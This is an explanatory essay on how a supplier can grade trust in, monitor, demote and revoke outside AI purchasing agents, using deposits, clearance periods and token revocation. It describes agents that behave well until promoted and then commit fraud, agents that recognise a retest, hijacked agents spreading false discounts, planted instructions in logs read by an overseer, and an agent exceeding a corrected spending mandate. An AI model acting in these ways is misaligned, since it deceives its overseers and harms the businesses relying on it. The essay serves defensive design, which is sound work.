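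Giving each skill its own trust level is especially important against contagion. Three hundred paid orders are evidence of how the purchasing agent handles orders, but they provide very little evidence about its messages. A false discount could also cost far more than €100, so an order limit doesn't cap the harm a message can do. Customers' free text therefore has to stay separated from agents that can change prices, even at the third level.

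Some systems combine everything into one score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness for authority as

$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R,$$

where trust $T$, stability $S$ and risk $R$ each range from 0 to 1. The score determines which of six levels the agent's readiness corresponds to. An agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.8 at zero risk and still 0.6 at maximum risk. With a formula like this, a long good record can outweigh an acute danger, so the supplier should let serious alarms suspend an agent regardless of its score. The simulation behind the paper attaches no concrete permissions to the levels.

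Most agents may never need the highest level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy and predicts that most real applications will stay in the lower three, where agents at most carry out tasks under supervision and people can interrupt them and reverse their actions. All of these designs are for organisations that control the agents they promote, so they offer little evidence about how graduated trust works with agents controlled by outsiders.

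### What a clean record proves

The supplier can judge a clean record with the same calculation as for an unknown issuer's agents. If a fraction $p$ of an agent's orders is bad, and each order is independent of the others, the chance of $n$ clean orders in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 clean orders, the supplier can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of the agent's orders are bad, and after 300, at most about 1%.

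This explains the limits in the table. A newcomer might be bad every time, so the supplier could lose up to €100 per order on average at the entry level. The bound is also €100 at the second level (10% of €1,000) and the third (1% of €10,000). The supplier therefore allows larger orders without raising this upper estimate of its average loss.

The calculation assumes that the supplier recognises every bad order and that the rate stays the same after promotion. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that occasionally misreads a part number, but they fail for one that behaves well to get promoted.

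### Good behaviour in order to be promoted

In the earlier reputation example, access to the supplier was worth €380 to the buyer in future earnings. If the buyer ordered up to its limit and never paid, the supplier would exclude it forever.

| Level | Gain from the fraud | Future earnings lost | Net gain | Deposit that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | €100 | €380 | −€280 | None needed |
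| Second | €1,000 | €380 | €620 | €620 |
| Third | €10,000 | €380 | €9,620 | €9,620 |

The buyer has no reason to cheat at the entry level. It places 30 clean orders, reaches the second level and can then gain €620 from a fraud. The 10% bound was correct for its past orders, but the buyer chose when the bound would stop applying. Reid and colleagues call this strategy "last-mile betrayal".

The buyer might wait even longer. If it places ten orders per period, it needs another 27 periods to get from 30 clean orders to the 300 required for the third level. A €10,000 fraud at that point has a present value of €10,000 × 0.95²⁷, or about €2,500, which is more than the €1,000 the buyer could take now. At one order per period, the third level is 270 periods away, so waiting makes no sense.

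A forfeitable deposit of €620 at the second level makes the buyer indifferent between fraud and honesty, and anything above that makes fraud a loss. The third level needs €9,620. These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The supplier always discovers the fraud, excludes the buyer for good and keeps the whole deposit. If it discovers only half of such frauds, the deposits have to rise to €1,620 and €19,620.
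- The buyer gains exactly the value of the unpaid goods. Stolen valves probably sell for less, which makes fraud less attractive.
- The buyer can't return under a new name. If it could do so cheaply, even taking €100 at the entry level over and over might pay.
- The deposit earns enough interest that leaving it with the supplier costs an honest buyer nothing.
- Access is worth €20 per period at every level. This is plausible if the buyer needs the same number of valves whatever its limit.

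The last assumption matters a lot, because if promotion lets the buyer earn ten times as much, its future earnings at the second level are worth €3,800 and it has no reason to steal €1,000. In general, honesty pays without a deposit when the buyer earns more than about 5.3% of its limit in each period, because 19 periods of earnings then exceed the limit.

Raising the limits slowly is an alternative to deposits, but it works only against some fraudsters. Suppose a fraudster places one order per period and gets no value from honest orders. With the tenfold jump in the table, he will wait 30 periods for the second level, because €1,000 then is worth about €215 today, more than the €100 he could take now. If the limit instead grew by less than about 5.3% per period, he would do better to cheat at once for €100. This is the early cheating that the economists hoped for. But honest buyers would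 then need at least 45 periods to reach €1,000 and 90 to reach €10,000. A buyer with €380 of future earnings would still wait, because it would lose more by cheating than the €100 it gained.

### Who can afford a deposit

If the deposit earns no interest, locking up €620 costs the buyer €31 per period at a discount factor of 0.95. Access is worth only €20 per period, so an honest buyer would rather stay at the entry level. For small companies the deposit may be a bigger obstacle than the 30 clean orders.

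At the third level the deposit is 96% of the order limit, so the supplier could almost as well ask for payment in advance, which would prevent unpaid orders more simply. Deposits are more useful against harm that advance payment doesn't cover, such as reservations that tie up stock or false payment details sent to the billing agent. A bank guarantee or credit insurance could replace a cash deposit. The buyer would pay a fee, and the bank or insurer would have its own reason to investigate the buyer.

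Newcomers are at a disadvantage even without deposits. In Rauch and Watson's model, a company that has found a good partner knows more about it than about any newcomer, so it tends to stay with the partner. Buyers that have reached the third level will similarly have an advantage over equally honest competitors that have not. The supplier could let newcomers either build a record or provide a guarantee, but the guarantee protects only against deliberate fraud and does not show that the agent is competent.

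Someone also has to decide when the buyer loses its deposit. If the supplier decides alone, it can gain €9,620 by falsely accusing a buyer at the third level. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the contract treat a task as successful unless somebody challenges it within a set period. The challenger must post a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles any dispute that software can't resolve. The deposit must stay locked until the period ends, or the buyer could withdraw it before anyone discovers a fraud.

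*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent AI overseer verify that the agent was malicious or negligent before the deposit goes to the harmed party or an insurance pool. Payment into a pool removes the supplier's incentive to make false accusations but leaves the supplier uncompensated. The overseer also needs protection from manipulation, since the logs it reads could contain a planted instruction.

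A deposit, like the threat of a bad reputation, doesn't deter an outsider who hijacks the purchasing agent, but it gives the supplier some compensation. The rules should specify in advance whether a hijacking counts as negligence.

### When the agent's model changes

The 3/n bound also assumes that the same agent will place the next order. If the buyer switches to a new model after 300 clean orders, the supplier has, strictly speaking, no evidence about the new combination of model, instructions and tools.

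Restarting the record after every change would be hard on honest buyers. An agent that places ten orders a month needs 30 months to reach the third level. If its model changes every six months, it collects at most 60 clean orders before the count restarts. A buyer might then keep an outdated model with known weaknesses, or change models without telling the supplier.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a more selective rule that separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. The 300 orders remain a true record, but some of what the supplier inferred from them may no longer hold. After a model change, as when the buyer replaces its agent, the buyer's payment history still applies, but the agent's ability to read part numbers needs a new test. The rule also covers changes outside the agent, such as a market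 disruption that creates conditions in which nobody has evaluated the agent.

The retest can take fairly little work. *Soei* (2026), a design for agents that write software, replays earlier tests and automatically demotes an agent if an upgrade makes its results worse. The supplier could send the purchasing agent a set of old quotes with known correct orders and keep it at the second level until it passes. This would catch ordinary mistakes but not an agent that recognises the test. The contract could also require the buyer to announce changes, with part of the deposit at risk if it conceals one.

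If the buyer starts ten copies of an agent with a €10,000 limit, the supplier's exposure could rise to €100,000. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats an agent's predecessors, copies and restored versions as a population under one allocation of authority. Under this approach, all ten copies share the €10,000, and restoring an old version doesn't restore a limit the supplier has since cut.

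### Stopping an agent that has already connected

Suppose the supplier's billing software detects that the purchasing agent has sent new bank details that match a known fraud. The supplier should suspend the agent before finding out whether the cause is a dishonest buyer, a hijacking or a stolen credential. It also needs to keep the logs, because it will have to establish the cause later.

Cancelling the credential may not stop the agent immediately. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept it until it expires even if the issuer has cancelled it. At 30 calls a minute, an agent could make 1,800 more calls after detection if its token had 60 minutes left, or 150 if it had 5 minutes left. Kolhe claims that agents carry out 5,000 operations a minute, and at that speed an agent could carry out 25,000 in those 5 minutes.

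The drawback of short-lived tokens is that the agent has to renew them often and can't work if the issuer's server is down. If the supplier checks every call against its own blocklist, it can cut off an agent in its own system without waiting for the token to expire. The token's lifetime then matters mainly at other companies that accept it.

When a supplier reduces its trust in an agent, it also needs to deal with orders it has already approved. In Shajari's example, a trading system approves an order under version 41 of an agent's authority and puts it in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's limit, which creates version 42. A program that submits queued orders without rechecking them would still submit this one. In Shajari's design, the last checkpoint before the trade rejects the order because its version is out of date. Tests of the design covered only simulated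 trading.

The buyer can make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with a mandate of $20,000. The buyer corrects this to $10,000 halfway through, but the agent checked its mandate only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. They recommend that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits.

### Permissions that the agent has passed on

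The purchasing agent may have handed work to helper agents, and the supplier has to stop those as well. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. A security problem at either end of a chain can then lead to restrictions on the other agents involved before anyone revokes a credential. Under this approach, the supplier would freeze the helpers' orders while it investigates and release them if the alarm was false.

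A system can also let each helper act only if it has recently received a signed proof that its parent agent is still active. The helper's authority then lapses soon after the parent loses its own, without a revocation message. If each proof lasts one minute, a helper making 30 calls a minute can make about 30 more after that loss. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes this as an existing technique and notes that the time limit depends on assumptions about timing and keys.

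Stopping every helper may be too much. Suppose a helper works for both the buyer's purchasing agent and a maintenance contractor, under separate authorisations. *VERA* (2026), a design for revocation across organisations, cancels only the withdrawn delegation, so the helper can continue its work for the other party. If both parties withdraw their authorisation at the same time, the system has to evaluate the two withdrawals together, because evaluating each separately would leave the helper active under the other authorisation.

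### Isolating the agents it contacted

Revocation doesn't undo what the purchasing agent has already written or persuaded other agents to do. The supplier should list every agent and file that received something from it since the first suspicious message, which may have arrived long before detection. The supplier should start with the quoting agent. It can take away that agent's permission to write to shared files, start a clean copy with memory from before the contact, and check the agent's outgoing quotes. It can then follow the pricing notes to the billing agent and the invoices.

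Isolation can do considerable damage to the business. If the quoting agent serves 200 customers, switching it off stops all their quotes. A clean copy without free-text messages could keep ordinary orders going. The supplier should prepare this copy before an incident, because the remaining agents may spread the harm in the time it takes to build one.

### Notice to the issuer and other hosts

The issuer can revoke the credential for every company that accepts it. But in the valve example the buyer is the issuer, and a fraudulent buyer won't revoke its own agent's credential. So the supplier also has to warn its carriers, its payment provider and other hosts it knows about.

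According to Kolhe, the data exposed in the Salesloft Drift theft included 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens. Cancelling Drift's credentials did not cancel those tokens, so Cloudflare needed the notice, which came three days later, to know what else to revoke.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* is a standard for requests to cancel a single token. A draft standard, *Global Token Revocation*, would let an outside party, such as an identity provider, ask a service to cancel all of a user's tokens. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, a paper on revocation at the gateways between agents and tools, listed the draft as work in progress in February 2026. As the paper's title suggests, a company may confirm that it has received a request before it has stopped every program that uses the token.

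Kolhe's complaint that companies have no standard way to receive revocation signals therefore seems slightly too strong. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework also defines messages that companies can use to tell each other about security events such as a revoked session. But the companies have to set up the connection beforehand, so the framework doesn't help the supplier warn a host it has never dealt with. A revoked session is also easier to describe in a standard message than an agent's attempt to persuade the quoting agent of a false discount.

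Reid and colleagues recommend that shared agreements require participants to report incidents to each other. A useful notice would identify the agent's key, the time and the behaviour, and separate what the sender saw from what it suspects. The recipient should verify the sender's signature and normally respond with a temporary restriction, because a competitor could send a false notice to get a rival's agent suspended.

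### False alarms and liability

Most admitted agents are harmless, so even a good detector will suspend many of them by mistake. In the earlier invented example, the supplier admitted 18 adversarial agents and about 970 others. If a detector runs once, catches 90% of the adversarial agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 26 alarms, of which about 10 are false.

If the detector runs daily and its errors on different days are independent, a harmless agent has a chance of

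$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

of at least one wrongful suspension in a month. That would affect about 250 harmless agents. A supplier that excluded every flagged agent would soon lose many of its customers.

*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends staged responses, from higher transaction costs and rate limits up to a full pause, along with safe procedures for resuming after an unjustified stop. The supplier could first slow the agent down and hold its larger orders while a clerk calls the buyer. It should reserve immediate suspension for signs such as a reported key theft or changed bank details. After a false alarm, the agent should get its previous level back, since otherwise the detector's mistakes would erase honest buyers' records.

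A wrongful suspension can cause losses, for example if the buyer's factory stops because the valves don't arrive. The contract should specify the grounds for suspension, how quickly the supplier must review it and whether the supplier owes compensation. Without some protection for reasonable mistakes, the supplier might hesitate to stop a dangerous agent or warn others about it, but complete protection would give it little reason to reduce false alarms.

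Tomašev and colleagues propose that when harm spreads, liability should follow the chain of contracts. If a helper's mistake causes the supplier a loss, the supplier claims against the buyer, and the buyer claims against the helper's operator. The buyer can't avoid responsibility by blaming its subcontractor. The proposal is less helpful when there is no contract, for example if another customer's agent repeats the false discount to a third company, which then loses money on it.

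### Acts that one side cannot undo

Demotion and revocation don't recover valves that the supplier has already shipped to a thief. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, in which a principal can still stop a deal before it becomes final. Both agents should also send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit, so that people or software can compare the two versions.

The supplier could make the clearance period depend on the buyer's trust level and the action. It might hold a newcomer's order for a day and release a third-level order after an hour, but always wait for a phone call before shipping to a new address. These delays are a nuisance to buyers with urgent repairs, who could pay in advance for faster delivery to their registered address, which reduces the risks of nonpayment and diversion.

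A clearance period can't protect confidential information, because the purchasing agent can copy it the moment it arrives. Reid and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the sending agent works only with placeholders. Just before transmission, separate software inserts only the real values that the recipient is authorised to see. Even if the purchasing agent persuades the quoting agent to reveal another customer's special prices, the quoting agent has only placeholders to send.
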